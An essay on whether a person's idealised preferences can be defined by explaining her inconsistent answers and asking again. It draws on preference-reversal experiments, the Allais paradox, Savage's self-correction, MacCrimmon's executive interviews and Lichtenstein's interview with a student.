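# Defining a person's idealised preferences by asking again after their inconsistencies are explained

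## The proposal and the concepts it needs

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks two options one way under one method of asking and the opposite way under another. The classic kind involves gambles. Suppose an experimenter offers a woman a safe bet with an 80% chance of winning $10 and a long shot with a 20% chance of winning $40. When he lets her choose one to play, she takes the safe bet. When he later asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she wants $7 for the safe bet and $9 for the long shot. She ranks the safe bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when setting prices.

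In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported three experiments in which people chose between paired bets and later bid for each bet separately. People who had chosen the bet they were more likely to win often bid more for the one with the larger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that the prize affects prices more than choices because people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward for the bet's other features, whereas choosing offers no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, likewise traced most reversals to people overpricing bets with large but improbable prizes. The woman's $9 fits that account, since the long shot pays only $8 on average.

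A friend who wants to buy this woman the bet she prefers could defend either purchase from her own answers. Welfare economists face the same difficulty if they hold to the ideal that Thoma (2020) calls anti-paternalist. They should rely on her preferences instead of imposing their own idea of what is good for her, but her preferences conflict. Reversals also occur outside gambling. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found them when people compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods, so an estimate of what clean air is worth to the public may depend on which question a survey uses. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post about AI systems that infer what people want, describes a similar problem in which a person's words and behaviour disagree and nothing in the system's design favours taking one or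 the other as the truth. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, raised the general question of how anyone can define preferences, and in what sense they exist, if different procedures produce different orderings.

### Axioms, and what a reversal breaks

Two answers conflict only if together they break some rule of consistency. In theories of rational choice, these rules are axioms, general requirements that a person's preferences should obey. Three rules matter most here, though the third applies to methods of asking as much as to preferences.

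Transitivity is the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to bread should prefer soup to bread.

Independence is the axiom that a preference between two gambles should not change when the same chance of the same outcome is mixed into both. Suppose a man prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. If both offers are changed to pay only when a coin lands heads, he should still prefer the first, now a 50% chance of $30, to the second, now a 40% chance of $45. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, requires both transitivity and independence.

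Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking. If a shopper would pay more for a packet of tea than for a packet of coffee, she should take the tea when offered one of the two for free. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment about two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. Some participants chose between the programmes, while others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the two options equally good. The two groups' preferences differed in a predictable direction.

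The woman with the two bets has broken at least one of these rules, but her answers alone do not settle which. If her prices reflect her preferences, she is indifferent between the long shot and $9, prefers $9 to $7, and is indifferent between $7 and the safe bet. By transitivity, she prefers the long shot to the safe bet. But she chose the safe bet, so her preferences run in a circle. Alternatively, her prices and her choice may not measure the same thing, in which case she has violated procedure invariance instead. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, presents these as the two apparent implications of the phenomenon, and Tversky and colleagues concluded that failures of procedure invariance are the main cause. The diagnosis matters because an adviser could truthfully respond to the same three answers by telling her either that her preferences run in a circle or that people tend to overprice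 long shots.

### The procedure

One response to the puzzle is to go back to the person. The proposal runs as follows:

1. Collect her first answers, for instance a choice between two bets and a price for each.
2. Find a conflict among them, relative to a stated rule.
3. Explain the conflict to her.
4. Invite her to revise any of the answers, or none.
5. Count her revised answers as her idealised preferences.

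In the following sections, a consultation means showing a person the conflict between her answers, explaining it and inviting her to revise them. Her answers afterwards count as revised even if she changes none of them, because she has reconsidered them.

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have under improved conditions of information, reasoning or reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, list rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to ponder as typical conditions. They note that writers in many fields think respecting such preferences is what truly serves a person's interest. Philosophers have built theories around an ideally informed version of the self. A consultation is much more modest. It teaches the woman one new thing about her own answers and gives her an occasion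 to think, but she knows no more than before about most other things.

The hope behind the proposal, that people will correct their inconsistencies once they recognise them, is an old one in this literature. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose between gambles. They conceded that the behaviour it described would lead to unacceptable inconsistencies, but wrote that such anomalies "are normally corrected by the decision maker when he realizes" that his preferences are inconsistent (quoted in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*). The experiments in later sections test this claim. Some critics reject the idea that choices shift with context because of errors of reasoning, which *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues is a basic misconception.

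Conflicts are also harder to find than they seem, because people's answers are noisy. Someone who mildly prefers the safe bet will still sometimes choose the long shot, and the prices she gives may vary even more than her choices. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out what choices and valuations should look like when preferences are stable, answers are noisy and people differ from one another. Under their most basic assumptions, stable preferences require only that each person favour the same option more than half the time, both when choosing and when pricing. A group could therefore choose the safe bet 90% of the time and price it higher only 55% of the time, even if nobody's preferences conflict.

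Their reanalysis covered 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers that had collected both choices and valuations from the same people. Across these datasets, roughly 70 to 80% of experiments showed the familiar pattern, with more people favouring the safer option in choices than in valuations. Yet even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed detectably from what stable preferences allow. But when O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to her own valuations and assumed that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in about half the groupings, as in the familiar pattern, and less cautious in the other half. A rejection might also mean that the assumption about distributions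 is wrong.

A conflict between one choice and one pair of prices may therefore be a slip. Someone who changes her answer after a consultation might have changed it anyway if asked again. To attribute such changes to the explanation, an experimenter needs to know how often people revise their answers when they see the same problem again without an explanation.

### Gilboa's test of irrationality

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test that shares most of these steps but uses them to define rationality. *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa 2010) calls a mode of behaviour rational for a particular person if she does not wish to change it when someone confronts her with an analysis of it. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa 2014) calls behaviour irrational for a decision maker if exposure to the analysis of her choices makes her "uneasy or embarrassed". Tversky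 suggested the word "embarrassed".

Gilboa excludes new facts from the analysis, since a person who regrets a bet because she lost it has learned nothing about her reasoning. He also requires that the analysis be one she could have carried out herself when she decided. His example is chess. If the rules keep the game finite, mathematics guarantees that one side can force a win or that both can force at least a draw, but nobody has a practical way to find out which. Most people would feel no shame at failing to play perfectly. Gilboa contrasts this with framing effects, in which a person's choice changes when the same options are described differently. He says that he has taught many classes in which students showed such effects and that none of them tried to defend their choices. He offers this as a conjecture from casual observation, and the evidence is too weak to support a stronger claim.

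The test is meant to help theorists decide what to do when people violate an axiom. If most violators regret their behaviour after an explanation, it makes sense to teach the theory. If most don't, Gilboa thinks the theory has failed as a guide to conduct as well as a description of it, and theorists should change it. He accepts an awkward consequence of making the decision maker the final judge: if two people give the same inconsistent answers, the one who understands the axiom and wants to revise counts as having been irrational, while the one who doesn't understand it counts as rational. An experimenter therefore has to check that people understand the axiom before drawing conclusions from a refusal to revise. Gilboa also concedes, in the 2014 text, that it is unclear how to measure embarrassment or whether someone could manipulate its expression. A footnote in the earlier text suggests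 a partial remedy, which is to repeat the same decision problem and compare choices before and after the analysis.

Embarrassment alone does not establish an idealised preference. Suppose the woman with the two bets is embarrassed when she sees her answers side by side. She can make them consistent by switching her choice to the long shot, which ranks the long shot first. She can also keep her choice and either cut the long shot's price below $7 or raise the safe bet's price above $9, which ranks the safe bet first. Her first answers fail Gilboa's test whichever change she makes. The proposal goes further by treating the change she makes as evidence of what she really prefers.

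### Whether she settles, and whether the explanation decided it

Two questions bear on that further step: whether the person reaches a settled answer, and whether a different fair explanation would have produced the same answer. Every case in the later sections gives evidence on at least one of them.

A settled answer is one that she gives with understanding and would give again. Some people may not have one. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* treats contradictory answers as a sign that a person lacks a clear preference between some pairs of options. If she lacks one, a consultation may leave her wavering or push her to pick something just to end the conversation. She may also understand the conflict and be content to live with it. In 1968, Lichtenstein recorded an interview broadly like this consultation, with a student whose bids and choices conflicted.

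Here, a fair explanation is accurate and intelligible, adds no facts about the options, and applies no pressure towards a particular reply. Many quite different explanations meet that standard. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) describe a range of dialogues between a decision theorist and a decision maker, from one in which the theorist supplies the "correct" answer to one in which he only challenges her intuition and logic. Even in the latter, he has to choose what to challenge. He could, without saying anything false or bullying her, tell the woman about overpriced long shots, which would direct her attention to correcting her prices, or tell her that she turned down the bet she valued more, which would direct it to correcting her choice instead.

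Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. Franklin and colleagues observe that people often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their social environment and how someone presents the issue. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report that many people revised their choices to fit a rule in studies that first introduced it in the abstract, but people often kept their choices in studies that challenged those choices directly. The studies also differed in other ways, so the contrast does not show that the explanation caused the different results.

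How much this should worry a supporter of the proposal depends on what a reversal is. O'Donoghue and colleagues distinguish two standard readings. On the first, the person has a stable preference and at least one method of asking fails to measure it. A consultation could then be a better method, and good methods should agree with each other. On the second, people have no stable preference beforehand and construct one in each setting. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, takes the evidence to suggest that this happens often, contrary to the usual assumption that questions reveal existing preferences. If so, the consultation is one more setting in which people construct a preference, and its result doesn't automatically rank above the answers it replaced.

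A definition of idealised preferences therefore has to require both that the person reaches a settled ranking and that the ranking does not depend on which fair explanation she hears. Suppose an explanation about prices would lead the woman to firmly prefer the safe bet, while an explanation about her choice would lead her to prefer the long shot just as firmly. Each answer would be stable and sincere, but neither could be called her idealised preference, because the adviser's choice of words would have decided it. Now suppose every fair explanation leaves her equally torn. Her response would not depend on the adviser, but she would still have no ranking for anyone to act on.

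*One-step hypothetical preferences* offers a way to state the demand more exactly, by treating a person's answers as a function of the short intervention she receives first, such as an argument or question. If *a(e)* is the ranking she settles on after explanation *e*, then on this definition her idealised preference between the two bets exists only if *a(e)* exists for every fair *e* and is the same for all of them. Gilboa's later work with colleagues contains a similarly broad condition. As Gilboa reports it, a decision is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person that it is wrong, so the condition covers every argument she might meet.

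No experiment can fully check a condition like that. The post concedes that nobody could test a human being on the vast number of possible interventions, and a person can hear about her own conflict for the first time only once. Experimenters can instead assign different explanations to people at random and compare the groups. If the groups' rankings clearly differ, the explanation changed how at least some people ranked the options. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because an explanation that pushed ten people towards the safe bet and ten others towards the long shot would leave the totals unchanged.

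## Savage corrects his own choices, and MacCrimmon questions executives

In May 1952, the statistician Leonard Savage went to a conference in Paris to present the axioms he would publish two years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. He later reversed one of the choices and wrote that he had corrected an error. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs his reasoning step by step. Savage explained the inconsistency himself after Allais posed the problem, so the episode comes close to a consultation with himself.

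### The Allais problem

Allais used French francs. Savage restated the problem in dollars:

| Gamble | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

The person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. He thought many people would not risk a large fortune for a chance at a very large one, even if the risk of getting nothing was small. When the same people compare Gambles 3 and 4, the chances of winning look nearly equal, so they choose the bigger prize.

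Either choice is easy to defend by itself, but the pair violates independence. To show why, Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, introduces an extra gamble, L, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing L amounts to a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The four gambles then look like this:

- Gamble 1: an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of $500,000
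- Gamble 2: an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $500,000
- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing
- Gamble 4: an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing

Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of $500,000, and Gambles 3 and 4 share an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, the shared part should not matter, so both choices should depend on whether the person prefers $500,000 to L. Savage's choice of Gamble 1 implies that he preferred $500,000, but his choice of Gamble 4 implies that he preferred L.

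Savage demonstrated the conflict with algebra. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility *u*, and ranks gambles by their average utility. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

*u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*($500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

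0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.90 *u*($0) > 0.11 *u*($500,000) + 0.89 *u*($0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*($0) from both sides gives

0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0) > 0.11 *u*($500,000),

which is the opposite of the earlier result. No set of utilities satisfies both, so ordinary caution cannot explain the pair. A cautious person can satisfy the theory by taking Gambles 1 and 3, and a bold one by taking Gambles 2 and 4.

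### A hundred lottery tickets

Savage could tell from the algebra that his choices violated his theory, but not whether to change the choices or the theory. He thought that a person who has tentatively accepted a theory of rational choice must study the cases where it seems to lead to the wrong choice, and decide each one by reflection.

His reflection relied on what he called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. Then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage's corresponding axiom, a close relative of independence, concerns events such as election results, whereas Allais had stated only probabilities. So Savage imagined a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets that would produce the right probabilities:

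| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket was one of those from 12 to 100, it made no difference which gamble he took in either pair. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 matches Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 matches Gamble 2. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He thought that this conclusion had "a claim to universality, or objectivity". He then consulted his "purely personal taste" and found that he would keep the gift, so he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as before, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, contrary to his answer at lunch.

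Savage wrote that in reversing this preference "I have corrected an error", though he still felt an "intuitive attraction" to his original pair. He conceded that in an important sense preferences cannot be in error, because they are entirely subjective, but he held that in a subtler sense they can be. To illustrate, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made an error.

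### What the table does

The ticket table is accurate, but it changes which quantities a reader compares. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that someone who sees only the probabilities compares a 90% chance of missing out with an 89% chance, and the difference seems negligible. When she sees the tickets, she compares a small chance of missing out with no chance, and the same one-point difference seems important. Similarly, the radio's price looks small beside the price of a car and larger when it stands alone. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains what makes one of these comparisons correct and the other a mistake.

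The table also specifies which tickets win, which Allais had left open. Suppose Gamble 3 paid on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 on tickets 12 to 21. The probabilities would be as Allais stated them, but no ticket would win under both gambles. Crossing out the shared outcomes would then remove only tickets 22 to 100, and would not leave a choice between a sure gift and a 10-to-1 chance. Savage could treat his arrangement as a faithful version of the problem because he already accepted that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter.

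A reader who doubts this could prefer Gamble 3 when the tickets line up as in Savage's table and still prefer Gamble 4 when she knows only the probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Savage and Allais can be refocused on transitivity and on the reduction principle, the rule that preferences between uncertain options should depend only on how probable each outcome is. Whether the table counts as a fair explanation depends partly on that rule, because the table adds information about the gambles that is relevant only to someone who rejects it.

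In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a person's decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. In his view, the analogy may or may not be cogent, and other arguments are sometimes better. If Shafer is right, a person who follows every step of Savage's table and is not persuaded has not necessarily misunderstood anything.

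### Why Savage changed that choice

Savage had to change one of his choices to satisfy his axiom, but he could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead. He stayed with Gamble 1 because he preferred to keep the $500,000, and Dietrich and colleagues argue that this preference was just as much an immediate reaction as his original liking for Gamble 4. He reasoned from it to a conclusion about Gambles 3 and 4, but the conclusion was no more secure than the reaction he started from. He had known all the sums and probabilities at lunch, so he was not correcting a misreading. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he favoured the new preference because he approved of the table as a way of seeing the problem. This is unsurprising, since his theory describes every uncertain choice as a table of that kind.

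The table may also have favoured the cautious answer. Once tickets 12 to 100 are ignored, Gamble 3 pays $500,000 for certain, which is what had attracted Savage to Gamble 1. An adviser could explain the same conflict in a way that favours the riskier gambles. Moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 means losing $500,000 on one ticket and gaining an extra $2,000,000 on each of ten others. Savage had accepted that trade at lunch. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 is the same trade, so by this explanation his mistake was turning it down. A person who heard this version might keep Gamble 4 and switch to Gamble 2.

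Both explanations are accurate, and they could lead the same person to opposite rankings of L and $500,000. Savage reports only the effect of one explanation on himself, and he had a theory to defend. Dietrich and colleagues raise a similar doubt about anyone else whom an adviser leads through the table. She might agree with each step and end up with two contradictory preferences between Gambles 3 and 4. The older preference might not disappear, or it might return when she looks at the probabilities again.

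### Allais's defence

Allais did not think the original pair needed correcting. Mongin shows from the conference records that Allais was asking whether a rational person should obey expected utility theory, and Allais thought not. His definition of rationality had three requirements. A person's preferences should form a consistent ordering. She should use objective probabilities where she has them. And if one gamble gives her at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of winnings, and a better chance of reaching some level, she should prefer it. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 violates none of these requirements.

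He offered two reasons why a sensible person might make that pair of choices. One is the value of certainty. A very prudent person may refuse to put a guaranteed fortune at risk, but when no option guarantees anything, she may reasonably become bolder and go by the average winnings, which are $55,000 for Gamble 3 and $250,000 for Gamble 4.

Allais's other reason was that the chances within a gamble can complement one another, so it is a mistake to evaluate them separately. Gamble 1 combines an 11% chance of $500,000 with an 89% chance of the same sum, which makes the prize certain. Gamble 3 combines the same 11% chance with an 89% chance of nothing. If Allais is right, Savage should not have set aside tickets 12 to 100, because they affect what the other eleven are worth.

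Mongin accepts these as genuine reasons for choosing Gambles 1 and 4 but denies that they show that choosing otherwise is irrational. He also thinks that few people would have the complementarity argument in mind while choosing, because it compares gambles from different pairs. They might well think of it later, when trying to justify their choices. A consultation puts participants in that situation, so a participant who cites complementarity may be giving a reason she did not have when she first chose.

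Allais and Savage agreed that people often overlook what the axiom implies. According to a passage quoted in *A Million for Sure*, Allais thought that many people accept the axiom without much thought because "they do not realize all the implications", some of which could be quite irrational for people in certain states of mind. Savage changed his choice after seeing an implication he had missed, but Allais expected others who saw it to give up the axiom. An experimenter who lets people revise their choices but never asks whether they still accept the axiom could therefore miss the response Allais predicted.

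### MacCrimmon's interviews

Mongin credits Allais with the idea that experiments could help settle what is rational. Allais put his problem to people he already considered rational, mostly decision theorists. In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968), Kenneth MacCrimmon instead studied 38 business people, who supposedly had practice making decisions. He tested five postulates, taken essentially from Savage's theory, and ran a separate experiment for each. He phrased the problems as simplified financial decisions, and one was a version of the Allais problem.

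In Mongin's account of the procedure for that problem, the participants first made their choices. MacCrimmon then gave them two written answers, supposedly from other people in a similar experiment. One answer chose the equivalents of Gambles 2 and 4 and defended them with an argument that paraphrased independence. The other chose the equivalents of Gambles 1 and 4 and appealed to the value of certainty. The participants had to write down which answer they selected and why. They repeated the process twice with small variations. Finally, MacCrimmon interviewed them in person to check that they had understood, and asked them to evaluate the competing arguments and any others they had thought of.

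Mongin reports that participants moved towards choices that satisfied independence during the interviews, but he gives no count. He also notes that MacCrimmon does not say how many of those who shifted had made their choices consistent with their reasons. This suggests that discussion made violations less common, but it does not show what proportion of people would correct themselves as Savage did.

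Savage restored consistency by moving to the cautious pair, Gambles 1 and 3, but the consistent written answer that MacCrimmon supplied recommended the riskier gamble both times. Participants who began with the common pair and then adopted this answer would have changed their first choice and kept their second, whereas Savage did the reverse. They and Savage would all now obey independence, but Savage would prefer $500,000 to L and they would prefer L. Counting how many people became consistent would not reveal this difference. To learn people's idealised preferences, an experimenter would have to record which consistent pair each person chose and vary the pair that the written argument recommended.

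MacCrimmon also specified which events produced each outcome, as Savage had done with his tickets, instead of giving only the probabilities. Mongin regards this as a flaw because it turns a test of independence into a test of Savage's related axiom. The participants therefore saw a problem closer to the version in which Savage reversed himself than to the one Allais had shown him at lunch.

### Whether the experimenter steered the answers

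The interviews are the weakest part of MacCrimmon's design. He meant them partly to clear up misunderstandings, but as Mongin observes, a participant could take a clarification as an argument for changing her mind. An interviewer who explains again why the shared outcomes are supposed not to matter may sound as though he is telling her the right answer. The shift that MacCrimmon emphasises occurred in these interviews, which he conducted face to face.

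Without the interviews, however, an experimenter may be unable to tell whether someone who refuses to revise has rejected the axiom or misunderstood it. Slovic and Tversky, who shared the worry about steering, replaced the interview with a written argument, which participants read before choosing again. Two other studies from the 1970s reduced the experimenter's role in different ways.

In 1974, Moskowitz also presented the arguments between two rounds of choices, but he let the participants discuss them freely with one another. He compared several visual displays of the same choice problems. By the final round, participants had moved towards expected utility theory, though Mongin reports that a significant proportion still made the paradoxical choices. Moskowitz's result is harder to attribute to an interviewer's persuasion, but a participant in a group discussion may change her answer because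 the argument convinces her or because she does not want to disagree with everyone else.

In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people, without any discussion, to choose between gambles in a wide range of problems and then to rate each of a long list of rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some of the rules restated axioms such as independence. Others contradicted them, including one that recommended preferring certainty in some circumstances. On average, participants rated the rules from expected utility theory lower than the rule about certainty. But all the averages were above 5, which suggests that people tended to agree with whatever rule they read.

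MacCrimmon and Larsson also compared the marks with the choices. One set of problems reduced the chances of winning in both gambles by the same proportion, as in the earlier example of a sure $30 against an 80% chance of $45. On these problems, 3 participants chose in full agreement with expected utility theory, 4 agreed partly and 12 clearly violated it. The 3 who agreed fully gave the theory's rules very slightly higher marks than the rule about certainty, while the 12 who violated it clearly preferred the rule about certainty. This is roughly what one would expect if people chose in line with the principles they accepted.

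The pattern did not hold in problems built like Allais's, where the two gambles share an outcome. Ten of the 19 participants made choices that fully satisfied expected utility theory, but on average even they rated its rules lower than the rule about certainty. Choices that satisfy an axiom are therefore poor evidence that a person accepts it. MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that "many careful, intelligent decision makers do seem to violate some axioms", even after reflecting on their choices. This conclusion has only limited support, because they never asked participants to choose again after rating the rules. The study also had only 19 participants and gave averages instead of individual results, so it is unclear how many knowingly rejected independence.

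In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) argue that identifying a mistake requires knowing which rule a person wants to follow, whether her choices break it, and how she resolves the conflict once she sees it. They note that each of these early studies collected only part of that information, or asked about particular problems instead of general rules, or gave participants no incentive to answer carefully.

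Mongin recommends combining the designs. Participants would make their choices, rate general rules, and then choose again. He would treat them as rational if their final choices agreed with the rules they had endorsed, whether or not those rules came from expected utility theory. A person who first violated independence, then endorsed it and changed her choices to match would count as rational. So would someone who endorsed the rule about certainty and kept Gambles 1 and 4. Mongin cautions that a person whose choices fit her rules from the beginning and never change may have reflected and found nothing to correct, or may simply be inert.

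## A student is told that his bids and choices conflict

Savage and the executives in MacCrimmon's study had to reconcile one choice with another. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, studied conflicts between people's choices and the prices they put on bets, and tried to talk people out of these conflicts. In May 1968, Lichtenstein questioned a student who had chosen one bet three times but put a higher price on the other. He understood the conflict and saw how it could make him lose points, but he couldn't say which answer he would change.

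### The original experiments

In their 1971 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic paired each safer bet with a long shot that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made their choices, then imagined that they owned a ticket to each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They priced the long shot higher 83% of the time when they had chosen the safer bet, but priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time when they had chosen the long shot.

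The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, the average was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices agreed with it. So by their own account, they were not reversing mainly on pairs they felt indifferent about. However, Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took significantly longer over choices that their prices contradicted, which suggests more hesitation.

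In the second experiment, 66 students stated the highest price they would pay for each bet. People usually demand more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, and Lichtenstein and Slovic expected selling prices to exaggerate the value of long shots in particular. With buying prices, the usual reversal became less common and the opposite one more common.

In the third experiment, 14 male undergraduates played for real money. Each made every choice and set every price three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded the student of his earlier ones and invited him to change them if they did not reflect his true feelings. The pricing rule made it in the student's interest to state his true price. A roulette wheel generated an offer, and the student sold the bet for that amount if it was at least as high as his price; otherwise he played the bet. If he set his price too high,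 he might miss an offer he would have liked, and if he set it too low, he might have to sell for less than the bet was worth to him. The students still put a higher price on the other bet in more than half of the pairs in which they chose the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; published in a journal in 1973). A professional dealer ran the game with a computer and a roulette wheel, and 44 players completed it, some more than once. They bought their own chips, and the biggest loss was $82.75.

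| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, favourable bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

*Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people made the choice named in the column heading.*

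The casino players also faced unfavourable bets, which they could pay the dealer to take away. If people start from the largest amount at stake when they set a price, they should pay too much to escape the bet with the larger possible loss. In 76% of the cases where players chose that bet over the other, they later valued it less than the other. This result counts against the idea that players asked high prices simply to keep their bets and enjoy the action, since that motive would have led them to pay less to escape a bet.

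Random slips are another possible explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it on the student data with a simple model. Suppose that a fraction *p* of answers reflect a true preference for the safer bet, and that people report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet, *d* the share in which both favour the long shot, and *b* and *c* the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies that

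*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

In the first experiment, the right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But a fraction multiplied by one minus itself cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. However, the model assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rates. O'Donoghue and colleagues have since shown how much more lopsidedness stable preferences allow under weaker assumptions.

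Economists had reason to hope that the effect would go away, because most of their theories assume that choices and prices express the same preferences. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as an attempt to discredit the psychologists' work. According to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Grether and Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate or greatly reduce the reversals, but the reversals persisted. Economists still disagree about the role of incentives. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier data and concluded that incentives for honest pricing bring choices and prices so close that stable preferences with errors explain the results as well as any model could.

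### Eleven students hear about their reversals

Eleven of the 14 students in the 1971 paper's real-money experiment made the usual reversal at least once, and an interviewer then tried to change the minds of all 11. The interviewer first explained the inconsistency. If a student would not revise, the interviewer became more directive, called the pattern inconsistent and irrational, and finally described a money pump, a series of trades that would drain the student's points.

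Of the 11 students, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused throughout and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings about the bets. The nine students' changes support the claim that people correct inconsistencies when they recognise them.

It is much weaker evidence of which bets the nine preferred, because Lichtenstein and Slovic do not report whether the nine changed their choices or their prices. The experiment also had no comparison group of students who answered again without an interview. However, the interviewed students had already reconsidered every answer twice, so a careless first response is a less likely explanation than in most experiments.

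Their comments suggest that some had made a mistake by their own standards and others had not. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the interviewer replied that his chance of winning was far below one half, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds. Another said that he used "two different models" for evaluating a bet and for picking one. He accepted that the models were therefore inaccurate but thought they were sound enough for betting, and he would not change them. A third said that a bet looked different when he had nothing to compare it with.

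### Lichtenstein's interview

Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* provides an audio excerpt from the conversation, which it dates to 1968. The student's bets and the threefold repetition match those of the real-money experiment. The published paper's sentence about the two who refused has a footnote offering readers an edited transcript of one participant's interview, so the student may have been one of the two.

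Bet A gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. On average, they were worth almost exactly the same:

- Bet A: (11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150) ≈ 489 − 104 = 385 points
- Bet B: (35/36 × 400) − (1/36 × 100) ≈ 389 − 3 = 386 points

He chose B all three times. He bid 500, 650 and then 550 points for A, and 400 points for B each time.

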